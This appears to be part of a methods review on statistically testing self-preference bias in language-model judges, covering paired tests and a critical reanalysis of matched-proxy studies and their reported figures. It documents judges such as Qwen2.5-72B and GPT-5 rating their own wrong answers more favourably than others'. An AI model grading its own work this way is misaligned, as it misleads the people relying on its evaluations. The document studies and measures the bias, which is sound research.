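In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed each judge the same selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Because the text was identical, its quality can't explain a difference between the two scores. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. However, this kind of pair measures only how judges react to the label, not how they treat their own unlabelled text.

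Comparing scores under the two labels cannot show which label moved the score. GPT-5.5 scored selections 0.32 points higher when they were labelled as its own than when they were labelled as another model's, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored them 0.30 points higher, so the two judges look alike. Comparing each labelled score with the same selection's unlabelled score shows how they differ. The "other" label lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 0.34 points, while the "own" label barely changed them. The "own" label raised Opus's scores by 0.28 points, while the "other" label barely changed them.

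The worked example pairs two responses to the same prompt, one by the judge and one by a proxy. Roytburg and colleagues used this design to re-examine earlier studies. For each prompt, they subtracted the judge's vote probability for the proxy response from its vote probability for its own. The judge, the prompt and the reference response are the same on both sides, so a confusing question is equally confusing in both comparisons. The two responses are still different texts, and although both lost to the reference response, one may have lost by a much wider margin. That difference stays in the result.

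One way to pair examples is to compare a model's verdict on its own response with an outside judge's verdict on the same response. This controls for the response's quality but not for differences in how the judges score. A lenient judge would look biased because it scores everything higher, including its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* relied mainly on ranks because a half-point from a generous judge does not mean the same as a half-point from a strict one. Every judge ranked the same eight answers, so every judge's ranks average 4.5 and none can be lenient overall. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers 2.94 positions higher than the other judges did, with a 95% interval from 2.84 to 3.04. Ranks do not remove differences in taste, so a judge that prefers long answers and writes them will still rank its own answers higher than other judges do.

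### Averaging the two orders first

Many judges favour the response shown first, or the one shown last. Suppose a judge gives its own response a vote probability of 0.75 when that response comes first and 0.45 when it comes second. A study that always put the judge's response first would report 0.75, which mixes a preference for the response with a preference for the position. If the position adds 0.15 in one order and subtracts 0.15 in the other, averaging the two orders cancels the position effect and gives 0.60. Choosing the order at random for each example would also give 0.60 on average, but each measurement would be 0.15 too high or too low, which would increase the standard error.

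Two judgments of the same pair of responses are not independent, so the analyst should average them before running the test. Entering them separately would count 200 questions as 400 independent examples. Roytburg and colleagues therefore queried each judge in both orders and averaged the probabilities.

When swapping the order of two responses reverses the judge's verdict, each response gets one vote, and averaging the verdicts instead of the probabilities gives 0.5. Such reversals occurred in 25% to 76% of pairs for the three judges in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. As *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, the two verdicts on such a pair pick opposite responses, so exactly one matches the gold label however good the judge is. Because the averaged votes can be 0, 0.5 or 1, a test for yes-or-no data can't be used. The analyst can either treat the averages as numbers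 or, as in the worked example, average the probabilities and then decide which response got the vote.

### Yes-or-no votes: McNemar's test and the exact sign test

In the worked example, the judge treated both losing answers alike on 146 of the 200 questions. Those questions add nothing to the difference. McNemar's test uses only the other 54, called discordant pairs. If $b$ is the number of questions on which the judge voted only for its own answer and $c$ the number on which it voted only for the proxy's, the statistic is

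$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(36 - 18)^2}{54} = \frac{324}{54} = 6.0.$$

Without bias, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared $z$. Here $z = \sqrt{6.0} = 2.45$, and the p-value is 0.014.

Studies state the same null hypothesis in two ways. In *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares two models on Yiddish text, it is that the two models are equally likely to be the correct one in a discordant pair. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which gives models the same prompts in Chinese and English, it is that the two overall pass rates are equal. These are equivalent because both rates include the questions with two votes, so the rates can differ only if $b$ and $c$ differ on average.

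The exact version skips the chi-squared approximation. Under the null, each discordant pair is a fair coin flip, so $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $b + c$ trials and probability 0.5. The chance of 36 or more heads in 54 flips is 0.0099, which makes the two-sided p-value 0.020. This is also the sign test, an older method that counts positive and negative differences and ignores their size.

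| Method | Statistic | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | $z$ = 1.83 | 0.067 |
| Paired difference | $z$ = 2.49 | 0.013 |
| McNemar | $\chi^2$ = 6.0 | 0.014 |
| McNemar with continuity correction | $\chi^2$ = 5.35 | 0.021 |
| Exact binomial (sign test) | 36 of 54 | 0.020 |
| Mid-p | 36 of 54 | 0.014 |

*Tests of the 9-point difference in the worked example.*

Advice on when to use the exact version varies. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it below 25 discordant pairs, and *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating models, uses it below 10. A computer can run it for any number of discordant pairs, so an analyst does not need either cut-off. However, because counts are whole numbers, its false-positive rate usually stays well below 5%, which reduces its power. The mid-p version compensates by counting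 only half the probability of the observed result.

The most common failure is having too few discordant pairs. With only five, even a 5–0 split gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so the test cannot reject at the 0.05 level, however many questions the study has. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *MameLoshnLM* applied it to individual tokens, which are probably not independent when they come from the same sentence.

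An effect size should accompany the p-value. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the odds ratio $b/c$, which is 2 in the worked example. The odds ratio alone can mislead, because a judge with 36 and 18 discordant votes in 20,000 questions would also have an odds ratio of 2 but a bias of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Reporting the difference in percentage points avoids this problem.

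McNemar's test also works for the gold-label null, where each pair consists of the judge's vote and the gold label. In the Chatbot Arena data from the previous section, GPT-4 disagreed with the human verdict 268 times, voting for itself in 160 cases and against itself in 108. That gives $\chi^2 = 52^2/268 = 10.1$ and a p-value of about 0.0015. The small bias of 2.3 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although errors in the human labels could still explain it.

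A sign test needs a rule for handling ties. The usual test drops them, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) counted them with wins for the second response when it tested for position bias. It found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions (p = 0.024) and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 (p = 0.458). Dropping any ties would have strengthened the result for GPT-4o-mini.

### Vote probabilities: the paired t-test

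A judge that gives its own answer 0.95 and the proxy's 0.55 voted for both, so McNemar's test discards the question. The paired t-test uses the whole difference of 0.40. The analyst computes the difference on each example, then divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The result follows a t distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, which is slightly wider than the bell curve when $n$ is small. The null hypothesis is that the mean difference in the population is zero or, in the one-sided version that Roytburg and colleagues used, at most zero. When Chae and colleagues ran a one-sample t-test on each judge's departures from its unlabelled scores, they were running a paired t-test under another name.

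The test requires independent examples and a roughly normal average difference, but the vote probabilities can have any distribution. In large samples, the central limit theorem makes the average difference roughly normal. Vote differences lie between −1 and 1, which limits how extreme any one example can be. The test is least reliable when the sample is small and a few large differences account for most of the average, as can happen with a judge that is nearly certain on most questions. Some of the reanalyses by Roytburg and colleagues had only 20 to 30 losses, so plotting the differences would be worthwhile.

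On the 0s and 1s of the worked example, the t-test gives $t = 2.48$ and a p-value of 0.014, nearly the same as McNemar's test. Wang explains that the direct method estimates the variance of the difference as $q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2$, where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the shares of examples that favour each side. The sign test assumes that $q_A$ and $q_B$ are equal, which removes the last term. That term is tiny when the difference is small, so the two tests give similar results.

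### Ordinal scores: the Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Scores from 1 to 7 are ordered, but the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7, so many researchers use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for judge scores. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026), a typical example, uses McNemar's test for multiple-choice answers and the Wilcoxon test for a judge's ratings of adequacy and fluency.

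Suppose a judge scores eight texts under an "own" label and an "other" label, and the differences are +1, 0, +2, −1, +1, +3, 0 and +1. The analyst drops the two zeros and ranks the remaining six by size, ignoring sign. The four differences of size 1 share ranks 1 to 4 and get 2.5 each, the 2 gets rank 5 and the 3 gets rank 6. The positive ranks add to 18.5 and the negative ones to 2.5. If every sign were a coin flip, 10 of the 64 possible patterns would be at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 10/64, or 0.16.

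The null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. People often overlook that this is a stronger condition than a mean of zero. If a label raises the scores of 80 texts by one point and lowers those of 20 texts by four, the average change is zero, yet the test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The test is right that the differences are asymmetric, but a researcher who reported that the label raises scores would be wrong about the average. Ranking the differences also assumes that a change of two points is larger than a change of one anywhere on the scale, so the test does not fully avoid the problem of unequal steps.

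### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

Two further methods replace formulas with computation, and both work for any kind of score.

The null hypothesis of the sign-flip permutation test is that the two measurements in a pair are interchangeable, as they would be if authorship made no difference. Swapping them reverses the sign of their difference, so the null hypothesis implies that the differences are symmetric around zero. The analyst flips the sign of each difference at random, recomputes the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average. The test requires independent pairs, but the differences need not be normally distributed. On yes-or-no votes it is identical to the exact sign test, because flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing. It also has the same smallest possible p-value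 as the sign test, which is above 0.05 with five pairs. In small samples, lopsided differences can make its p-value misleading as a test of the mean.

The paired bootstrap simulates drawing new questions. The analyst draws $n$ examples with replacement from the original $n$, keeping both measurements of each example together, and recomputes the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis that the mean difference is zero. Resampling the two conditions separately is an easy programming mistake, and in the worked example it would give the unpaired standard error of 4.9 points. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average because the formula gives the same answer. It is more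 useful for complicated estimates, such as the ratio of two rates.

The bootstrap is less reliable with small samples, because resampling cannot produce a kind of example that the sample missed. If every discordant pair in a small sample happens to favour the judge, the same will be true in every resample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many small evaluations for which the right answer was known. For paired yes-or-no data, basic bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time did so 63% of the time with 15 examples and 89% with 100. Some of these simulations were deliberately extreme. With samples from real benchmark results, the figures were 83% and 95.5%. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 examples.

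### How much the choice matters

The same simulations compared the tests at the 0.05 level on samples of 20 to 100 examples.

| Test | Yes-or-no | Continuous, 0 to 1 | Ratings, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sign test | 1.0 / 28.4 | 3.2 / 43.9 | 2.5 / 40.8 |
| McNemar mid-p | 1.9 / 33.2 | – | – |
| Sign-flip permutation | 1.0 / 28.4 | 4.8 / 54.1 | 2.7 / 43.2 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.7 / 35.4 | 4.8 / 53.7 | 4.1 / 47.2 |
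| Paired t-test | 2.8 / 36.9 | 4.9 / 54.2 | 4.7 / 49.2 |
| Bootstrap | 2.9 / 37.0 | 6.6 / 58.1 | 5.7 / 51.5 |

*False-positive rate / power, in percent, from the simulated data of Arawjo.*

The bootstrap has higher power on continuous scores and ratings, but it produces too many false positives. Arawjo recommends the mid-p test for yes-or-no data and Wilcoxon's test for everything else, partly because Wilcoxon's test is slightly more cautious in small samples. However, the performance results in the table give little reason to prefer it to the t-test. A bias study usually needs to report an average difference in points or in vote probability, and the t-test's null hypothesis is about that average. Wilcoxon's test makes more sense when the analyst does not trust the distances between scores.

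Arawjo also warns researchers never to run tests on raw judge scores. That warning concerns studies that use the scores in place of human ratings, where any bias in the judge distorts the conclusion. A test for self-preference examines the judge's own votes, so the warning applies only to gold labels that come from models.

Running several tests on the same votes adds little evidence. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models with a binomial test, a z-test and a bootstrap, and called a result significant if at least two of the three agreed. Tests this similar will disagree mostly when a p-value is close to 0.05, and requiring two to agree does not make such a result any stronger. Naming one test in advance is simpler.

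## Testing a judge against a matched proxy

A judge that could not solve a problem may accept wrong answers to it no matter who wrote them, so a vote for its own wrong answer need not be self-preference. To test for this, Roytburg and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) showed the judge another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether it voted for that answer as often as for its own.

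Their results for Qwen2.5-72B on the mathematics problems of MATH500 show why the comparison matters. When the judge was wrong and Mistral-7B was right, the judge's average vote probability was 99.6% for its own answers and 94.7% for other models' wrong answers, so it preferred almost any answer to Mistral-7B's correct one. When Mistral-Small was the model that was right, the averages were 21.2% and 4.4%. The judge therefore favoured itself more against Mistral-Small, with a gap of 16.8 points, than against Mistral-7B, with a gap of 4.9, even though its raw rate was lower against Mistral-Small. Both gaps come from a handful of problems, since this judge had only 20 losses in total.

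### From losses to a t statistic

The test uses only the judge's losses, because unearned votes are the harmful part of self-preference. For each loss, the analyst looks through other models' responses to the same prompt and keeps those that also lost to the same reference response. These are the proxy responses. In the notation used earlier, model $K$ can supply a proxy on prompt $x$ if

$$G(x, o_K, o_R) = G(x, o_J, o_R).$$

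The test matches two responses to the same prompt, so the models themselves don't have to be matched. A strong model can supply a proxy on the few questions it got wrong, and a weak model will supply one on most questions. The test excludes any loss that has no matching response.

The judge then compares each proxy response with the reference response, using the same instructions as for its own and both presentation orders. If several proxies are available, the analyst averages the judge's vote probabilities for them before subtracting:

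$$d(x) = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - \frac{1}{|K_x|} \sum_{K \in K_x} s_J(x, o_K, o_R),$$

where $K_x$ is the set of models with a matching response to prompt $x$. Suppose the judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.62 and gives three other wrong answers 0.55, 0.40 and 0.31. Their average is 0.42, so the paired difference is 0.20. Each loss contributes one difference however many proxies it has, so a question that every model failed does not count for more than the rest.

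The last step is the one-sided paired t-test from the previous section, with one difference per loss and the null hypothesis that the mean of $d(x)$ is at or below zero. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the mean difference was 20.0 points and the p-value was 0.00037. With 20 losses, that p-value corresponds to a $t$ of about 4.0 and a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 10 to 30 points. The judge almost certainly treated its own wrong answers more favourably than the proxies, but the size of the difference is far less certain.

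### Four earlier studies, retested

The largest group of tests repeats those in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, with the same eleven judges and seven reference models on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+. A second group reuses the responses and gold labels that Chen and colleagues released for AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and translation. Roytburg and colleagues took gold labels for the news summaries of Panickssery and colleagues from a newer model, GPT-5.2, after checking its instructions against a small set of human judgments. They took QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, from a fourth study, which had paraphrased answers to disguise who wrote them.

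The project covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Its main results table has 54 rows, one for each judge on each dataset, with losses totaling 23,399. The 37,448 pairs presumably include comparisons that were not used in these tests.

| Judge and dataset | Losses | Votes for own | Votes for proxies | Difference | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 20 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 0.0004 |
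| Gemma-2-27B, MATH500 | 99 | 42.7 | 41.3 | +1.4 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 873 | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 | < 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MBPP+ | 107 | 50.1 | 50.5 | −0.4 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 45 | 25.8 | 15.5 | +10.3 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 59 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 1.000 |

*Average vote probabilities for losing responses, in percent, from selected results of Roytburg and colleagues. The proxy column is the own-response rate minus the reported difference.*

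How often a judge votes for its own losing responses can be a misleading measure of bias without its rate for equally losing responses by other models. Gemma-2-27B voted for its own wrong answers to mathematics problems 42.7% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers almost as often. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-32B voted for its own inferior responses only 22.3% of the time, which was still more than twice its rate for equally losing responses by others.

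The baseline therefore changes which judges look biased as well as how biased they look. On the programming tasks of MBPP+, the small Qwen2.5-3B had the highest unearned self-vote rate of the eleven judges, but none of this apparent bias remained after the matched comparison. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest rates but showed the largest difference in the matched comparison. The practical lesson, according to Roytburg and colleagues, is that a team trying to reduce self-preference would often fix the wrong judges if it chose them by their raw rates.

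Results also varied by task. On MATH500, only two of the eleven judges significantly favoured their own wrong answers, and the differences for seven were inconclusive. On MMLU, seven of the eleven significantly favoured their own wrong answers. The MMLU result surprised Roytburg and colleagues because multiple-choice questions have objective answers, and they suggest that models learn to find a certain style of explanation persuasive. A simpler explanation is that a judge that chose C still treats C as correct when it grades, so it gives a lower score to a proxy that chose D.

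### The 89.6% figure

Descriptions of the best-known figure from this work, 89.6%, conflict. In the paper itself, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty and conclude that only 10.4% exceeds the baseline. The two figures sum to 100%, so 89.6% must be the share that the baseline removes, which is also how Chae and colleagues read it. In the conference abstract, however, Roytburg and colleagues write that the results that stay significant cover 89.6% of "total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most self-preference is real. According to a summary for general readers, the signature of true self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances. That cannot be right, because 28 of the 54 results remained significant.

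Even with the right reading, the percentage is easy to misunderstand. Let $u$ be the judge's average vote probability for its own losing responses and $v$ its average for the proxies, so that the matched difference is $u - v$. Roytburg and colleagues compute the reduction for each row as the drop from $u$ to $u - v$, divided by $u$:

$$\frac{u - (u - v)}{u} = \frac{v}{u}.$$

The "reduction" is the ratio of the two vote rates. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 it is 34.1/54.1, or 63%. Averaging the ratios over the 50 rows outside the news summaries gives about 89.5%, which matches the published figure except for rounding. Including the four news-summary rows raises the average to 93.5%, so the published figure seems to leave them out.

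A judge that votes at random has a reduction of 100%, because it votes for its own losing responses at the same rate as for other models' losing responses. A careful judge with no self-preference that makes occasional mistakes also has a reduction of 100%. To get a reduction of 0%, a judge would have to vote for some of its own losing responses and never for another model's. The percentage therefore assumes that every vote for a judge's own losing response was initially counted as self-preference, including random votes.

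The same bias can also produce very different percentage reductions. A judge with rates of 50% and 40% has a reduction of 80%, while one with rates of 20% and 10% has a reduction of 50%, although both favour themselves by 10 points. The matched differences are easier to interpret. They average 4.8 points over the 50 rows and 10.1 points over the 28 significant ones.

The correction was still needed because *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* called the raw rate a "harmful self-preference propensity" and read high values as overconfidence in the judge's own answers, without measuring how the same judge treated answers it had not written.

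It is less clear that uncertainty explains the part that the baseline removes. To measure uncertainty, Roytburg and colleagues used the binary entropy of each vote,

$$H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1 - p)\log_2(1 - p),$$

which is 1 when the judge gives both responses a probability of 0.5 and falls to 0 as it becomes certain. In 41 of 56 experiments, entropy was higher on the questions that the judge had failed, which supports the idea that hard questions make for hesitant votes. They also found that entropy on a judge's own losing responses had a correlation of 0.85 with entropy on the proxies, and took this as a sign that self-preference does not drive the votes. But entropy ignores which response the judge prefers. A judge that gives its own wrong answer 0.8 and the proxy 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 both times, so a complete change of verdict in its own favour would leave no trace. Nor are all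 the removed votes hesitant. When Qwen2.5-72B gave other models' wrong answers 94.7% against Mistral-7B's correct ones, it was confident and mistaken.

### Differences in the other direction

The one-sided null hypothesis covers both a difference of zero and a difference of −20 points, because neither is evidence of self-preference. GPT-4's p-value of 1.000 on CNN/DailyMail means that its votes lay far on the negative side of zero, not that they fitted a difference of zero. Thirteen of the 54 rows have a one-sided p-value of 0.975 or more, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05 or less with the judge favouring the proxies.

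| Dataset | Rows | Favours own (p < 0.05) | Neither | Favours proxies (p ≥ 0.975) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Translation and TruthfulQA | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| MMLU | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| MBPP+ | 11 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| News summaries | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 28 | 13 | 13 |

*Recount of the main results of Roytburg and colleagues.*

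All 28 results in favour of the judge would also pass a two-sided test, since their largest p-value is 0.022. In a two-sided analysis, 41 of the 54 rows would be significant, 28 in one direction and 13 in the other. The published summary, in which about half the findings lose their significance, groups those 13 rows with the 13 inconclusive ones. If no judge treated its own responses differently from the proxies, chance would produce one or two p-values of 0.975 or more in 54 tests, before correcting for multiple tests.

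Some of the 13 are trivial, such as the 0.2-point difference for the near-random Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is significant only because the model had many losses and its votes barely varied. Outside the three AlpacaEval rows, though, the differences range from 4.7 to 22.8 points, as large as most of those that count as self-preference.

These judges may undervalue their own work, or the proxies may have written better responses that still lost to the reference. The second explanation seems likely for the news summaries, where all four differences are between −17 and −23 points. GPT-4's proxies there were Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all more recent models. If GPT-4 preferred their summaries because they were better, its votes reflect good judgment and are weak evidence of how it treats its own work.

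The second explanation also affects the positive results. If poor matching can produce a difference of −20 points when the proxies are better than the judge, it can produce one of +20 when they are worse. A large negative difference is therefore the best available warning that the matching has failed, but a one-sided test does not flag it. Reporting both tails or a confidence interval would have shown it.

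### Are two losing answers equally bad?

Two responses that lost to the same reference may have lost by different margins. Any competent judge would vote more often for a wrong solution with a small error in its last line than for one that makes no sense from the start. If the judge wrote the nearly correct solution, its preference for that solution looks like self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues reply that matching single responses also balances the models' overall ability. A proxy much stronger than the judge will rarely fail on the same questions, so it will supply few of the matched responses. To check, they compared each judge's win rate with the average win rate of its proxies, weighted by how many responses each supplied. The two rates had a correlation of 0.85 and were close to equal. Part of that correlation is expected, because a weak reference model raises both rates and a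 strong one lowers both.

The reply also doesn't hold for proxies much weaker than the judge. Such a proxy fails on nearly every question that the judge fails on, so it supplies a response almost every time. The strongest judges in the pool therefore face mostly weaker proxies, while the weakest judges can only face stronger ones. That alone would make strong judges look biased towards themselves and weak ones look biased against themselves. The results roughly fit this pattern. On MMLU, the difference rises steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion, and it is −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that larger models favour themselves more, as earlier studies had found, but the choice of proxies could produce the same trend.

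Errors in the gold labels bias the result in the same direction. The perfect judge from the earlier discussion of label errors truly wins 90 of 100 comparisons. When 10% of the labels are wrong, it has 18 apparent losses, half of which are really wins. A proxy that truly wins 50 of 100 has 50 apparent losses, of which 5 are really wins. If the errors in the two labels are unrelated, the judge correctly votes for itself in 50% of the matched losses and for the proxy in 10%, so the test shows a self-preference of 40 points even though the judge made no mistakes. With a proxy as strong as the judge, the difference would be zero. This problem matters most on AlpacaEval, where other models produced the gold labels, and there too the larger Qwen2.5 judges had the larger differences.

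Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, addressed the problem of unequal mistakes more directly. Instead of comparing two responses, each judge saw one program and one test from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and decided whether the program met that test. They measured how often each judge marked a test as passed when the program had actually failed it. They divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20.2.

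One possible explanation for GPT-5's high ratio is that it writes better programs, whose remaining faults are harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio fell to 13.7 among the hardest programs to assess, and was 14.7 in the next group and 7.4 in the one after that. GPT-5 had no programs in the easiest group. Difficulty thus explains some of its apparent bias but not most of it. Results were more mixed for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B, whose overall ratio of 6.0 dropped to 1.1 among the hardest programs (95% interval 0.6 to 1.8) but was 4.0 and 7.4 in the two easiest groups. These ratios are large partly because good judges make few mistakes, which makes the denominator small.

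Pombal and colleagues hold constant how hard a response is to judge, but they compare failures on different problems. A matched proxy answers the same problem as the judge's own response, though its flaws may be easier or harder to see. An analyst with several outside judges could control for both the problem and the difficulty by keeping only the proxies that the outside judges find about as hard to reject as the tested judge's own response.

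### Changing which proxies count

Roytburg and colleagues tried other rules for choosing proxies. The first kept only proxies that gave the same final answer as the judge. This handles the case where the judge chose C and still evaluates C as correct, since every proxy also chose C and only the explanation differs. It also handles many errors in an answer key, because if C was right, the label is wrong for both the judge and the proxy. The second rule kept the two proxies whose overall accuracy on the task was closest to the judge's.

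| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 (1.7) | +7.9 (2.5) | +7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 (1.7) | +11.8 (2.4) | +3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 (1.8) | +13.5 (2.3) | +2.1 (3.2) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.8 (1.5) | −3.1 (1.9) | −3.9 (2.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 (1.9) | −5.4 (2.8) | −3.7 (4.2) |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | +3.2 (3.8) |

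*Average matched difference on MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU in percentage points, with standard errors, for six of the eleven judges of Roytburg and colleagues.*

The three judges at the top of the table still favoured their own answers when the proxies had made the same mistake, which is good evidence that they were not just favouring a particular wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-72B, the difference shrank by more than a third, so that probably explains some of its preference. The results were weaker under the rule based on accuracy. Of the eight judges whose difference exceeded two points in either direction, seven moved closer to zero, as expected if poor matching had inflated both the positive and the negative values. Only Qwen2.5-72B stayed more than two standard errors above zero, although using just two proxies also made the estimates noisier.

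The checks show four sign changes, although Roytburg and colleagues describe the results as consistent and report only two, both small. Qwen2.5-14B's values were so close to zero that its change of sign is meaningless, but Gemma-2-27B moved by ten points. The column for all proxies also disagrees with the main results. It gives Gemma-2-27B a difference of −6.8 points, but the main results give 1.4, 0.9 and 8.4 points on the three datasets, and no weighted average of these can be negative. The checks must have used different data or a different calculation, so they do not directly confirm the main table.

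If a judge also favours models from its own family, using them as proxies would raise the baseline and hide self-preference. A third check therefore excluded them, which raised the average difference from 2.0 to 2.3 points. This small change suggests that same-family proxies did not distort the overall result, though the average could hide larger changes for a few judges. In matched comparisons from the same data where both responses had won, the average difference was almost exactly zero, so on average the judges gave themselves extra credit only for losing responses.

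The average also hardly changed when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the calculation on questions with at least two proxies, at least three, and so on. A question has many proxies only if many models lost on it, so this suggests that self-preference was not concentrated in the questions that most models failed.

### Reasoning before the vote

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and recommended this to reduce the bias. A matched proxy can show whether reasoning makes a judge less partial or only more accurate. If reasoning only improves accuracy, votes for the proxies should fall along with votes for the judge's own answers.

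Roytburg and colleagues asked five judges to reason step by step on the three tasks with checkable answers, and call the results inconsistent. They report that self-preference rose overall on MMLU. The raw rates rose for four of the five judges, but the matched difference fell for all five. For Llama-3.3-70B, the unearned self-vote rate rose from 65.4% to 68.2% while the difference fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points. Reasoning apparently made this judge accept more wrong answers in general but favor its own less. On MBPP+, the difference fell for four of the five judges. On mathematics, it rose for three, including Qwen2.5-14B, which went from −2.8 to 18.4 points.

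The difference was smaller with reasoning in 11 of 15 cases, which is more favorable to the remedy than Roytburg and colleagues suggest. But the comparison is loose. Qwen2.5-32B had 66 losses on MMLU without reasoning and 765 with it, so the two sets of results come from different samples of questions or opponents, which may explain part of the change.

The rerun also failed to reproduce the most striking of the original improvements. Qwen2.5-7B's unearned self-vote rate on MATH500 fell from 56.9% to 19.3% in the original study, but only from 49.7% to 46.6% in the rerun. The lowest rates in the original study came from models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. Roytburg and colleagues only prompted ordinary models to think step by step, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning makes a judge treat its own mistakes the same way as other models' mistakes.

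## Separating bias from quality with several judges and models

A matched proxy needs a gold label for every comparison and another model that lost on the same prompt. When several models answer the same prompts and judge one another's answers, the analyst can take the baseline from their votes instead. A judge's votes on other models' answers show how it judges when its own answers are not involved, and other judges' votes on its answers show how good those answers are.

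### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, each judge compares responses that should be about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions. Two outside models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two responses to the same instruction as equal if their averages differed by at most 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. In one pair, both responses recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

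Each judge compared its own response with an equally good one, in both orders. The self-choice rate $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own response both times. For the baseline, the judge compared two other models' responses that were equal in quality to each other and to its own. The researchers named one of the two as the target, and $\rho_0$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the target both times. The bias is $\rho - \rho_0$, and the null hypothesis is that it equals zero.

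The baseline is not 0.5, because a judge that changes its choice when the order changes has not picked either response twice. By definition, every pair enters the baseline two times, once with each response as the target. If the judge picks the same response in both orders, exactly one of these entries counts. If it reverses, neither does. So if $c$ is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice survives the swap,

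$$\rho_0 = \frac{c}{2}.$$

A judge that is consistent on 80% of pairs ($c = 0.8$) has a baseline of 40%. The study used about 900 entries for most judges, far fewer than the definition allows, so the researchers probably drew a sample. Random sampling adds noise but leaves the expected value at $c/2$.

| Judge | Picks own twice | Baseline | Implied consistency | Bias | Correct on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
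| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | 87 | +30.7 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 68 | +22.6 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6 | 35.2 | 70 | +12.4 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | 74 | +2.4 | 82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.1 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | 84 | −22.9 | 84 |

*Six of the 20 judges in* *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges**, in percent and percentage points. Implied consistency is twice the baseline.*

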